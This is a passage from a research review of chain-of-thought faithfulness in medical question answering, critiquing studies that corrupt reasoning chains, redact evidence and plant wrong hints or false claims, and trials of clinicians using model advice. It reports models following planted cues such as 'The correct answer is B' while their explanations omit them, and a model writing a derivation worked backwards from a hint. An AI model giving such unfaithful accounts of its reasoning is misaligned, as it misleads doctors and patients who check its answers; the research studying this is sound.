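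BioMistral is one of two models whose chains averaged about 21 words, too few to mention much of a case. Meditron has by far the lowest rate, but only because its answers kept changing. Its accuracy was 24%, slightly below random guessing. HuatuoGPT-o1 and the DeepSeek model are the only reasoning models in the table, and both are far smaller than the leading reasoning models of 2026.

The paper describes all 14 models' scores on a second measure as close to chance. Half of the score is for changing the answer after clinically meaningful edits, and half is for keeping it after harmless ones. A model that changed its answers at random would score about 0.5, but a model that correctly kept every answer would also score exactly 0.5, with no credit on the first half and full credit on the second. Since the clinicians found that nearly all the edits left the original answer defensible, a score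 near 0.5 can't distinguish careful models from careless ones.

### Corrupting the chain and removing it

Xu and colleagues ran two other tests that examined the chain of thought more directly. In one, they damaged the chain but left the question intact. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and 11 of them stayed within 1.6 points of their original score. The largest fall was 4.1 points, for OpenBioLLM 8B.

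These edits were mild, however. None of them replaced a true medical statement with a false one. The edit meant to change a decisive detail only shifted a number by 1 to 7. The added notes were about mathematics, such as a reminder that the order of operations applies. After truncation, the model could use the full question to write the missing steps again, whereas in the 2023 version of the test it had to answer from the shortened chain.

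Accuracy can also stay the same while many answers change, as the LogiQA result showed. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If damaging its chains turns 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, it still scores 60, although 20 answers have changed. The paper's appendix reports how often answers changed for the ordinary open models, with truncation figures for seven of them. The accuracy column averages over five kinds of chain edit.

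| Model | Change in accuracy | Answers changed by an irrelevant note | Answers changed by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.7 points | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −1.2 points | 1% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 points | 3% | 20% |
| Med42 8B | +0.6 points | 5% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 points | 16% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | +1.7 points | 15% | 30% |
| Meditron 7B | −3.2 points | 40% | 53% |

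In every model, truncation changed more answers than the irrelevant note did, by 8 to 18 points. The note is a useful comparison because it shows how often answers change when the medical reasoning stays intact. Truncation may have changed more answers partly because it removes a late sentence that already names the chosen option. Even so, the results don't fit the paper's description of these chains as "written but not read".

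The other test removed the reasoning. Across the nine ordinary open models, the median accuracy was 0.4 points lower with a reasoning prompt than with a direct prompt, which agrees with wider evidence that written reasoning often fails to help such models. Xu and colleagues treat this as a third sign that the reasoning doesn't determine the answer, but the results for some models suggest the opposite. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1 points lower when it reasoned, so the reasoning must have changed its answers to at least 12% of the questions, mostly for the worse.

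Telling a model to rely on its reasoning made little difference. In a further check, the team told GPT-4o mini that its final answer letter had to follow from its written steps, and to revise the steps until it did. Clinically meaningful edits then changed 4.4% of its answers, up from 3.2%, but harmless edits also changed more answers, 2.5%, up from 1.2%.

### Decorative reasoning can still be faithful

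Xu and colleagues call a chain decorative if it doesn't cause the final answer letter, and unfaithful if it also misdescribes what did cause it. A decorative chain may still help someone check the answer.

The sickle cell case shows the difference between a decorative chain and an unfaithful one. Suppose a model settles on "missense mutation" as soon as it processes the question, because the painful hands, jaundice and earlier attacks match sickle cell disease, and then writes a chain citing those findings. Deleting the chain wouldn't change the answer, so the chain is decorative, but it is still faithful because it lists the findings that led to the answer. If the model had settled on the answer because of the boy's ethnicity alone, the same chain would be both decorative and unfaithful.

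An experiment that only alters the chain can't distinguish these two cases. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) rightly concludes only that when answers hardly change after a chain is altered, the chain is weak evidence of how the model computed them.

To detect unfaithfulness, researchers need to know what influenced the answer and whether it appears in the explanation. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) estimates both by changing one fact at a time in a MedQA question, measuring the effect on the model's answers, and comparing this with how often the fact appears in the model's explanations. In one question, the patient's mental status on arrival influenced a Claude model most, with an effect score of 0.32, compared with 0.10 for the next most influential fact. Mental status never appeared in Claude's explanations. This is a single question, chosen as an illustration, but it is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness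 than a high Chain-Decoupling Rate because the omitted fact was shown to affect the answers.

### Hiding the evidence that a model cites

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested newer and stronger models in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*: ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their first experiment, which they call causal ablation, used 100 MedQA questions and no exemplars. Other experiments in the paper deal with hints and biased exemplars.

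Each model had to answer in up to five steps and support each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quoted passage at a time in the question with "REDACTED" and asked the model to answer again. If the answer changed, they counted the step supported by that passage as causal.

In one example, a six-month-old boy has had repeated bacterial infections. He has light skin and silver hair, and his white blood cells contain large vacuoles full of microbes. The diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. The researchers first hid the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections" but left in the next sentence, which described his several hospital stays for bacterial infections, so the model lost almost no information.

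The researchers removed evidence from the question, and the model then wrote new reasoning about what was left. The paper describes this as removing reasoning steps, but the researchers never edited a chain. The experiment therefore measures whether an answer depends on each quoted finding, and can't show whether the chain determines the answer.

On average, hiding a quotation changed the answer 10% to 12% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues take this low figure as a sign that the stated reasoning often doesn't produce the answer. But exam cases usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a quotation can be a good reason for an answer even if hiding it doesn't change the answer. For example, a doctor who could no longer see that the boy had silver hair would still recognise the syndrome from his blood cells.

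The paper's second argument is that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them. The damage rate is the share of removals that made an answer wrong, among questions the model first answered correctly. The rescue rate is the share that made an answer right, among questions it first got wrong. The paper bases this argument on the damage rate minus the rescue rate, which was negative for all three models.

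That conclusion doesn't follow, because the two rates apply to groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT-5 first answered 92 of the 100 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly. A 5% damage rate among the 92 means about 4.6 correct answers lost, while a 31% rescue rate among the 8 means about 2.5 gained. The last two columns below repeat this arithmetic for each model, using the paper's rounded rates.

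| Model | First accuracy | Damage rate | Rescue rate | Correct answers lost, per 100 | Correct answers gained, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 5% | 31% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 11% | 14% | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 9% | 22% | 8.0 | 2.4 |

All three models lost more correct answers than they gained. For ChatGPT-5, the net loss of about 2 matches the reported fall in accuracy from 92% to 90%. For Claude, the main text gives a fall of 1 point and the appendix gives 8. The calculated net loss of 7.5 supports the appendix.

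The rescue rates are uncertain, and ChatGPT-5's is based on only eight questions. The researchers also used the models' default settings, under which the same prompt can produce different answers, and did not rerun the unaltered questions to see how many wrong answers would have become right anyway. They suggest that future studies compare "REDACTED" with a neutral placeholder. Another useful comparison would be to hide a random phrase that the model had not cited. If that changed as many answers as hiding the quoted evidence, the quotations would be a poor guide to what the model relied on.

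### Cases where the answer ought to change

Question edits are more useful when their effect on the correct answer is known. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses such edits in arithmetic. The researchers change one intermediate value and use a program to calculate the new answer. They also make a placebo edit, which changes the wording but not the answer. A model that handles the problem properly should give the new answer after the first edit and keep the old one after the placebo.

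No program can calculate the correct diagnosis after a medical case is changed, so someone has to write the cases in pairs. For the baby with the rash, the matching case might keep the age and high fever but add red eyes, cracked lips and a rash that appears while the fever lasts. The answer should then change from roseola to Kawasaki disease, and a chain that still supported roseola would be plainly wrong. A chain that doesn't mention a change in the baby's sex may still be fine.

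MamaBench consists of 217 such pairs from maternal and child health. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Moyondafoluwa and colleagues (2026) used it to test a clinical reasoning model they had adapted from Google's Gemma 4 31B. When the model answered directly, it got both cases right in 53.5% of pairs. When it reasoned first, and the researchers prompted it to finish any incomplete answers, it got both right in 63.6%. The 10-point gain suggests that the written reasoning affected the answers by helping the model use the details that distinguish the two cases. However, the result comes from one model trained specifically to reason about clinical cases, and the model received extra prompting in the reasoning condition.

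Much of the reasoning may still come after the model has settled on an answer. In 94 of the 434 cases, the model didn't give a usable answer on its first attempt, usually because it was still reasoning when it neared the 3,000-token limit. In 75 of those 94, the model had already stated a diagnosis in the unfinished text, and it gave the same diagnosis in 67 of those 75 when the researchers had it finish. Continuing sometimes changed the diagnosis. In one case, the model first settled on juvenile arthritis but finished with the correct diagnosis, osteosarcoma, a bone cancer.

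Adewuyi and colleagues read the unfinished chains but did not alter them, so the 67 matches don't show whether the stated diagnosis influenced the final one or whether the model would have given it anyway. Replacing the diagnosis in each chain with a plausible rival, then having the model finish, would help to separate these possibilities. If the model adopted the rival, its answer would depend on the text. If it returned to its original diagnosis, it might have caught the mistake by rechecking the case, or it might have ignored the chain.

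## Does the written reasoning disclose what swayed the answer?

The written reasoning often doesn't disclose what swayed the answer. To test this, researchers add a cue (text that points towards a particular answer) to a medical question and check whether a model that follows the cue also mentions it. When the cue changes the answer, there is a known influence to disclose. The Chain-Decoupling Rate, by contrast, counts only answers that stayed the same after an edit.

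Disclosure depends on the kind of cue and on which text the reader sees. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before it answers, then a visible response for the user. In the largest medical test, the traces of two open models mentioned most cues, but the visible responses usually left out a bare assertion such as "The correct answer is D", even when the model had followed it.

### Exemplars that share an answer letter

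A few-shot prompt can contain a cue by accident. For example, four of the five answers in Singhal and colleagues' MedQA prompt are D. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues created such a pattern on purpose, reordering the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the next question too. They wrote detailed arguments for it even when it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of non-medical tasks.

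Afolabi and colleagues tried a similar pattern on newer models, using the same 100 five-option MedQA questions as in their experiment with hidden quotations. Each question followed three exemplars that gave only a final answer letter, without reasoning. The models had to write one to three sentences of reasoning themselves.

| Model | Accuracy, exemplar answers vary | Accuracy, exemplars all B and B correct | Accuracy, exemplars all B and B wrong | Chose B when it was wrong |
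|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 93% | 92% | 94% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 86% | 90% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 80% | 97% | 1% |

Accuracy neither rose when B was correct nor fell when it was wrong, as it would have if the exemplars had drawn the models towards B. Claude made ten mistakes when B was wrong and chose B in two of them, close to the 2.5 expected if the mistakes were spread evenly over the four wrong options. No explanation mentioned the position of the answer, but the position apparently didn't influence ChatGPT-5 or Claude.

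Gemini's results are harder to dismiss. Its accuracy was 17 points lower when B was correct than when B was wrong, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. It may have avoided B after seeing three Bs in a row, in which case its written reasoning left out something that influenced its answers. The paper treats the changes as minimal and doesn't discuss this possibility.

Afolabi and colleagues suggest that current models may be more robust than those of 2023, or that MedQA questions are too easy for a pattern of answer letters to matter. Three exemplars without reasoning are also a fairly weak cue. Small models remain vulnerable, since similar exemplars made MedGemma 4B choose option A for most questions.

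### Wrong hints after the question

An explicit hint had a far larger effect on the same three models. In their next experiment, Afolabi and colleagues removed the exemplars and added a line after the options, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B." The models had to explain their reasoning in two to four sentences and then answer with a letter.

| Model | Accuracy, no hint | Accuracy, wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
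|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Following the hint can be reasonable. Someone who writes "the correct answer is B" under an exam question may well have the answer key, and developers train these models to take account of what users tell them. But an honest explanation would give the hint as a reason. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini gave only medical reasons for answers they had mostly rejected when there was no hint.

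Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations when the hint was wrong and in none when it was right. Perhaps it mentioned the hint only when the hint conflicted with its own assessment, though the experiment didn't test this. Claude followed wrong hints 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned them. Still, when an explanation mentions a hint, the reader knows what to check.

The true disclosure rates could be somewhat higher, because the team used a script that searched for phrases such as "based on the hint" and "the hint suggests". The script would miss "I was told that the answer is B", which lacks the word "hint", and it discarded phrases such as "although the hint points to B", even though they disclose the hint. The team checked a sample by hand and found no disagreements, and it describes the rates as lower bounds.

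Reasoning models also often fail to mention hints that influenced their answers to general questions. Chen and colleagues (2025) put an answer in the prompt and examined cases where it influenced the model. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the supplied answer in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

### Seven kinds of hint in MedOmni-45°

"The correct answer is B" is an unusually blunt cue. Ji, Guo and colleagues compared seven kinds of hint, several of them subtler, in *MedOmni-45°*, a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference in 2026.

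| Hint | How it favours an option |
|---|---|
| Guideline | Presents the option as what clinical guidelines support |
| User suggestion | Has the user propose the option |
| Highlighting | Formats the option so that it stands out |
| Questionable source | Cites ambiguous or unreliable information |
| Structured meta-hint | Implies the answer through structured text such as metadata |
| Evaluation context | Builds a preference for the option into the scoring or setting |
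| Earlier response | Refers to an answer that the model supposedly gave before |

The benchmark has 1,804 multiple-choice questions, 500 of them from MedMCQA. A language model drafted the rest based on Chinese medical textbooks and licensing exams, and medical annotators checked its drafts. Each kind of hint comes in two versions that favour different options. With the original, that makes 15 versions of each question. The team gave these to seven models from 2024 and 2025.

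Ji and colleagues use two measures of safety. Let b be the model's answer without a hint, a its answer with one, and h the option the hint favours. The model has switched to the hint if a = h and b ≠ h.

- **Anti-sycophancy** is 1 − P(a = h and b ≠ h), the share of hinted questions on which the model did not switch.
- **Faithfulness** is the share of switches in which the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

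The paper's formula defines faithfulness differently, as the share of all hinted questions on which the model both switched and mentioned the hint. By that definition, a model that switched on 20% of questions could score at most 20%. This doesn't fit the results, in which QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored up to 84% for faithfulness while resisting hints better than average. A figure caption describes the measure as a conditional probability, which matches the definition in the list above.

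GPT-4o resisted hints well, but its faithfulness was only about 20% to 30%, so when a hint did change its answer, the written reasoning usually didn't disclose that. OpenAI's o4-mini often declined to show its reasoning, and the team left it out of the faithfulness results. Across the models, average faithfulness was below 10% for structured meta-hints and for references to an earlier response, although the latter rarely changed the answer. Hints that cited guidelines had little effect on either measure.

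Ji and colleagues combine the two measures into a safety score and report a "universal trade-off" between safety and accuracy, but the evidence for it is thin. The correlation is −0.53, and with only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in five. The models' accuracy also ranged only from 78.2% to 82.8%. The 45° in the benchmark's name refers to the line on a plot where safety and accuracy are equal, and QwQ-32B came closest to it, at 43.81°. A model below the line could get closer simply by becoming less accurate, so closeness to the line is a poor target.

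Ji and colleagues also misread one of their own correlations. On the MedMCQA questions, faithfulness and anti-sycophancy had a correlation of −0.72. They conclude that models more susceptible to hints were less faithful, but the negative correlation means that these models were more likely to mention the hint when they gave in to it.

### False evidence against a bare assertion

Misleading text in a real case may contain a false medical claim or just name an answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared the two kinds on the same questions. They used the 8,627 medical reasoning questions in MedMisBench, a clinician-reviewed benchmark by Zhou and colleagues that pairs each question with a fabricated claim supporting one wrong option. For each claim, Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote an assertion that named the same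 option without giving a reason.

Each cue was a single sentence after the answer options. In a question about the liver, for example, the false evidence was that segment VIII drains into the left bile duct system, when the segment belongs to the right side of the liver. The matching assertion was "The correct answer is D."

The study covers three reasoning models. Two are open and show their reasoning traces: a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.4, a leading commercial model from March 2026, shows only its response. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the wrong option that the cues supported.

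| Model | No cue | False evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% |

The assertion had more effect than the false evidence on every model. The gap was widest for GPT-5.4, whose accuracy fell from 78.1% to 65.3% with the false evidence and to 44.0% with the assertion. One plausible reason is that a model with good medical knowledge can recognise a false claim about the liver, but "The correct answer is D" contains no medical content to check.

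Random variation between runs can't explain these results. Linzmayer and Elhadad sampled the distilled DeepSeek model repeatedly without any cue, using questions it had first answered correctly from a subset of the benchmark. It switched to the target option in only 5.2% of the new samples, compared with 69.4% of questions under false evidence and 86.0% under the assertion. Missing images can't account for the overall effect either, because only about 7% of the MedMisBench questions refer to an image that the dataset doesn't include. On those questions, a cue may be the most useful information the model has.

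The supposed source of a cue strongly affected GPT-5.4's answers. Compared with no cue, the model chose the target option 71 points more often when the assertion was attributed to an authority such as a clinical guideline, 53 points more often when no source was stated, and 4 points more often when it was attributed to the patient. In MedOmni-45°, by contrast, guideline hints had little effect, but the wording and models were different.

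### What the traces and responses disclosed

Linzmayer and Elhadad measured disclosure on 1,153 questions in which the cue had no stated source and the false evidence reinterpreted a detail of the case. They used GPT-4.1 to label whether each text mentioned the cue. On 100 texts, its labels closely matched a human annotator's (kappa = 0.94).

The two open models' traces mentioned the cue in 81% to 98% of cases. Visible responses did so in 7% to 90%, depending on the model and the cue. The first two columns of figures below cover all responses. The last two cover only responses in which the model followed the cue, and are estimated from the paper's rounded percentages and counts.

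| Model | All responses: evidence mentioned | All responses: assertion mentioned | Cue followed: evidence mentioned | Cue followed: assertion mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 14B | 90% | 27% | 99% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46% | 7% | 83% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 13% | 95% | 17% |

When GPT-5.4 followed false evidence, its response nearly always repeated the false claim. When it followed a bare assertion, about five responses in six didn't mention the assertion. A response that didn't mention the cue was much more likely to have followed it if the cue was an assertion (61%) than if it was false evidence (2%).

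Part of this difference comes from the marking rules. A response counts as mentioning false evidence if it states the claim, even as the model's own knowledge. For example, "segment VIII drains to the left" would count, although a reader couldn't tell that the claim came from the prompt. For a bare assertion, the response has to refer to the assertion itself, and concluding that the answer is D isn't enough. The figures for false evidence therefore show that the response stated the bad reason, so a knowledgeable reader could challenge it, but not that the model identified its source.

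Linzmayer and Elhadad also asked a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, to pick out the swayed answers without seeing the cue. It caught more of them from gpt-oss-120b's open trace than from any model's visible response. It did best when given a description of the typical signs of a swayed answer, but the researchers had based that description on the same data they used for the test, so it could do worse on new cases. Without the description, the distilled DeepSeek model's trace was no more useful than its response.

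### When each cue takes effect

A few traces never mentioned the cue that had swayed the answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad examined 40 of these from the distilled DeepSeek model, 20 for each kind of cue, to find where the influence entered. They cut each trace after every fourth sentence and attached the part before the cut to the same question without the cue. The model then finished the reasoning 30 times from each cut. Since the question no longer contained the cue, any shift towards the wrong answer had to come from the partial trace.

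With false evidence, the median trace reached a 50% chance of producing the wrong answer about 35% of the way through, compared with about 72% for a bare assertion. False evidence seems to shape how the model interprets the case from early on, while an assertion has its effect closer to the conclusion.

The team ran the reverse test on 40 silent traces that had resisted the cue, this time leaving the cue in the question. The chance of the wrong answer fell to 50% earlier for false evidence (29% of the way through the trace) than for assertions (55%). This supports the same order, though the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

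All of these traces come from one fairly small model, and the researchers had no matching traces from questions without a cue. A model may normally settle on an answer late in its reasoning. If so, the late rise under assertions would be weak evidence that the assertion had an effect.

### Is an undisclosed cue proof of unfaithfulness?

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It doesn't have to describe every internal computation. A hint that changed the answer is causally important, so an explanation that omits it is unfaithful under this definition. Chen and colleagues also count such omissions as unfaithful.

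Barez and colleagues warn that many researchers treat written reasoning as a record of how a model works. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, then checked the medical ones further. Of 35 papers on medical AI, 14 had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful.

Written reasoning can misdescribe how a model reached its answer, as well as omit what influenced it. In their clearest example, Lindsey and colleagues gave a Claude model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that passed through the value 0.8 and arrived at 4. An analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

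*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, by Zaman and Srivastava, argues that leaving a hint out of the chain of thought does not by itself show that the chain misreports how the model reached its answer. A language model's computation is spread across many components at once, and any readable account has to compress it, so a chain may omit the hint and still accurately report other parts of the process.

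Zaman and Srivastava repeated the usual hint test on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using general knowledge and science questions. At least 80% of the chains that followed a hint did not mention it. They then ran other faithfulness tests on the chains that omitted the hint. Replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. In another test, they altered the model's weights to make it unlearn a single reasoning step, then checked whether its direct answer changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the testable chains that omitted the hint had a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

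These results show that many silent chains influenced the answer, but not that they explained it correctly. Suppose someone adds "The correct answer is D" to the case of the baby with the rash, and the model's written reasoning cites the long fever as evidence for Kawasaki disease. If replacing that reasoning with dots changes the answer, the reasoning helped to produce it. A reader would still be wrong to think that the fever alone led to the answer.

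Zaman and Srivastava's next test asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 chains per question and kept those that followed the hint. If c of the n remaining chains mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen chains does so is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B's score came close to 0.9 at k = 16. The other two models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or marked by black squares, extra chains made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the silence about the professor was incompleteness, which more text can repair.

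The score can be high even when few chains mention the hint. If each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time (1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup>), but a patient who read one answer would see no mention in 87% of cases. The difference in scores between hints doesn't show why chains leave a hint out, because any hint that almost no chain mentions will score low even after 16 attempts.

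Zaman and Srivastava's strongest argument is that a hint can influence the answer through written reasoning that never mentions it. They report that such reasoning carried part of the hint's influence. Linzmayer and Elhadad found the same in medical questions, where reasoning that didn't mention the cue pushed the model towards the wrong answer even after they had removed the cue. This counts against the idea that such reasoning is always added after the decision and has no effect on the answer. These findings don't show that the reasoning is a full account of the decision, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful.

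Barez and colleagues reply briefly that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. The two sides partly disagree about what "unfaithful" means. For someone checking a diagnosis, an omitted influence matters if knowing about it would have changed their trust in the diagnosis. A doctor treating the baby with the rash would need to know that the model chose Kawasaki disease because the prompt named it.

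How often models disclose what swayed them is also uncertain, because the measured rate depends on the hints, the questions and the rule for recognising a mention. For DeepSeek-R1, Barez and colleagues cite a rate of 39% from Chen and colleagues and 59% from a similar test by Chua and Evans. Zaman and Srivastava used a model to judge mentions, and it agreed with their own labels only 80% of the time. Having several judges mark the same medical explanations would show how much of the variation comes from the marking.

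## Can clinicians and patients rely on the written reasoning?

Written reasoning can help doctors use a model's advice, but trials have not shown that it reliably helps them reject wrong advice. For patients, the largest trial found that using a chatbot to assess symptoms was no better than managing without one.

Berger and colleagues say that chain-of-thought methods make a model's medical decisions more transparent and easier to scrutinise. Testing that claim requires experiments with readers, and most of the experiments below studied advice in general rather than written reasoning.

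### Does an explanation help doctors catch errors?

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group worked without a model. The others saw GPT-4's advice, including its mistakes, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with a chain of thought of about 190 words.

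The last column below shows how often radiologists chose GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong. Where a cell has two figures, the lower one is for cases where the explanation was correct.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no model | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% or 31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63% or 80% |
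| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The chain-of-thought group did best, but its 7.2-point lead over the diagnosis-only group is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Some of that lead probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote a chain of thought and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One extra correct case could add up to 5 points to the group's score. Among cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format, the chain-of-thought group scored 94.0% and the diagnosis-only group 89.6%, but the difference was not significant. A regression that adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes still favoured the chain of thought (p = 0.016).

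Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors. Their data support this only in comparison with radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who read a chain of thought followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. They were also no less likely to accept a correct diagnosis when the chain contained errors (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%). However, only four of the 20 chains led to a wrong diagnosis, so the trial could have missed a moderate protective effect.

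The list of five diagnoses produced the most misplaced trust, even though it resembles the way doctors are taught to consider alternatives. The researchers suggest that readers see a list of named options as complete and are less likely to think of others. This is a reason to test clinical styles of reasoning on doctors before assuming that a familiar format makes errors easier to spot.

### What happens when doctors receive wrong advice

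Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. Researchers can measure it by planting errors in the advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

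Half of the physicians received recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, this group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 14.0 points lower than the other group's. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. The trial varied only whether the advice was correct, so it can't show whether written reasoning would have reduced the loss.

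An earlier trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, did vary whether clinicians saw an explanation. The explanations were visual, with no written reasoning, and highlighted what the AI model had focused on. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without, for patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 points with a standard model and its explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased model. Explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model.

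These explanations revealed the bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An explanation can therefore show what influenced a model without protecting the reader from that influence. A sentence such as "I chose D because you suggested it" is probably easier to interpret than a highlighted area on a scan, but none of these trials tested written disclosure.

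Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the later ones.

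Readers may also be unable to tell afterwards whether a model helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same rated it. Asking users whether a model's explanation helped is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it improved their decisions.

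In other trials, physicians have used a model freely, without planted errors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to GPT-4 with physicians using conventional resources. The first group could ask GPT-4 for explanations but did not reason significantly better, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. *AI Consilium* describes a later trial in which access to GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about patient care but took them more time. It also describes a 2026 trial in which AI support improved diagnosis, whether the physician or the model gave the first opinion. Physicians with a model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either of these two trials. So a human reviewer can remove some of a model's errors and also overrule some of its correct answers.

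Most of this evidence comes from written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that few randomised studies have tested advice given while a doctor is still questioning the patient. A doctor in a consultation has less time to read a chain of thought than a study participant does.

### What patients make of the answers

Afolabi and colleagues compared the judgments of doctors and lay readers. They took 30 questions from Reddit's r/AskDocs forum and asked ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for concise answers. Five physicians and ten lay participants rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written each one. The raters did not see the models' reasoning traces.

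The physicians rated ChatGPT best for accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency, and lowest for potential harm. They flagged an invented fact in only one of their 450 reviews. The lay participants rated all three models favourably and about equally.

The two groups rated different qualities, so their ratings don't necessarily mean that patients can't tell better medical answers from worse ones. Lay participants scored how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how trustworthy they seemed. Answers can be equally clear and practical even if one is more accurate, so only the trust ratings bear closely on whether patients can tell the difference.

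Five physicians and ten lay readers are too few to represent doctors or patients. The lay readers were about 25 years old on average, half were studying for a bachelor's degree, and nine lived in Europe. Most of the physicians were still in specialist training.

The researchers also looked for correlations between the two groups' ratings. Lay readers tended to find the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate harder to understand, but they tended to trust the Gemini answers that physicians rated more accurate. Five physician ratings, three lay ratings and three models give 45 correlations, and about two would look significant by chance.

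The physicians rated qualities such as logical consistency and accuracy, which are aspects of soundness. The abstract calls this assessing faithfulness, but the physicians could not tell from the answers how the models had produced them.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of whether chatbots help people make decisions. The researchers gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what condition might be responsible and what to do, such as whether to seek emergency care. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any other source.

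Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. None of the three models was a reasoning model, so participants read ordinary replies without separate reasoning traces. The trial did not compare replies with and without explanations.

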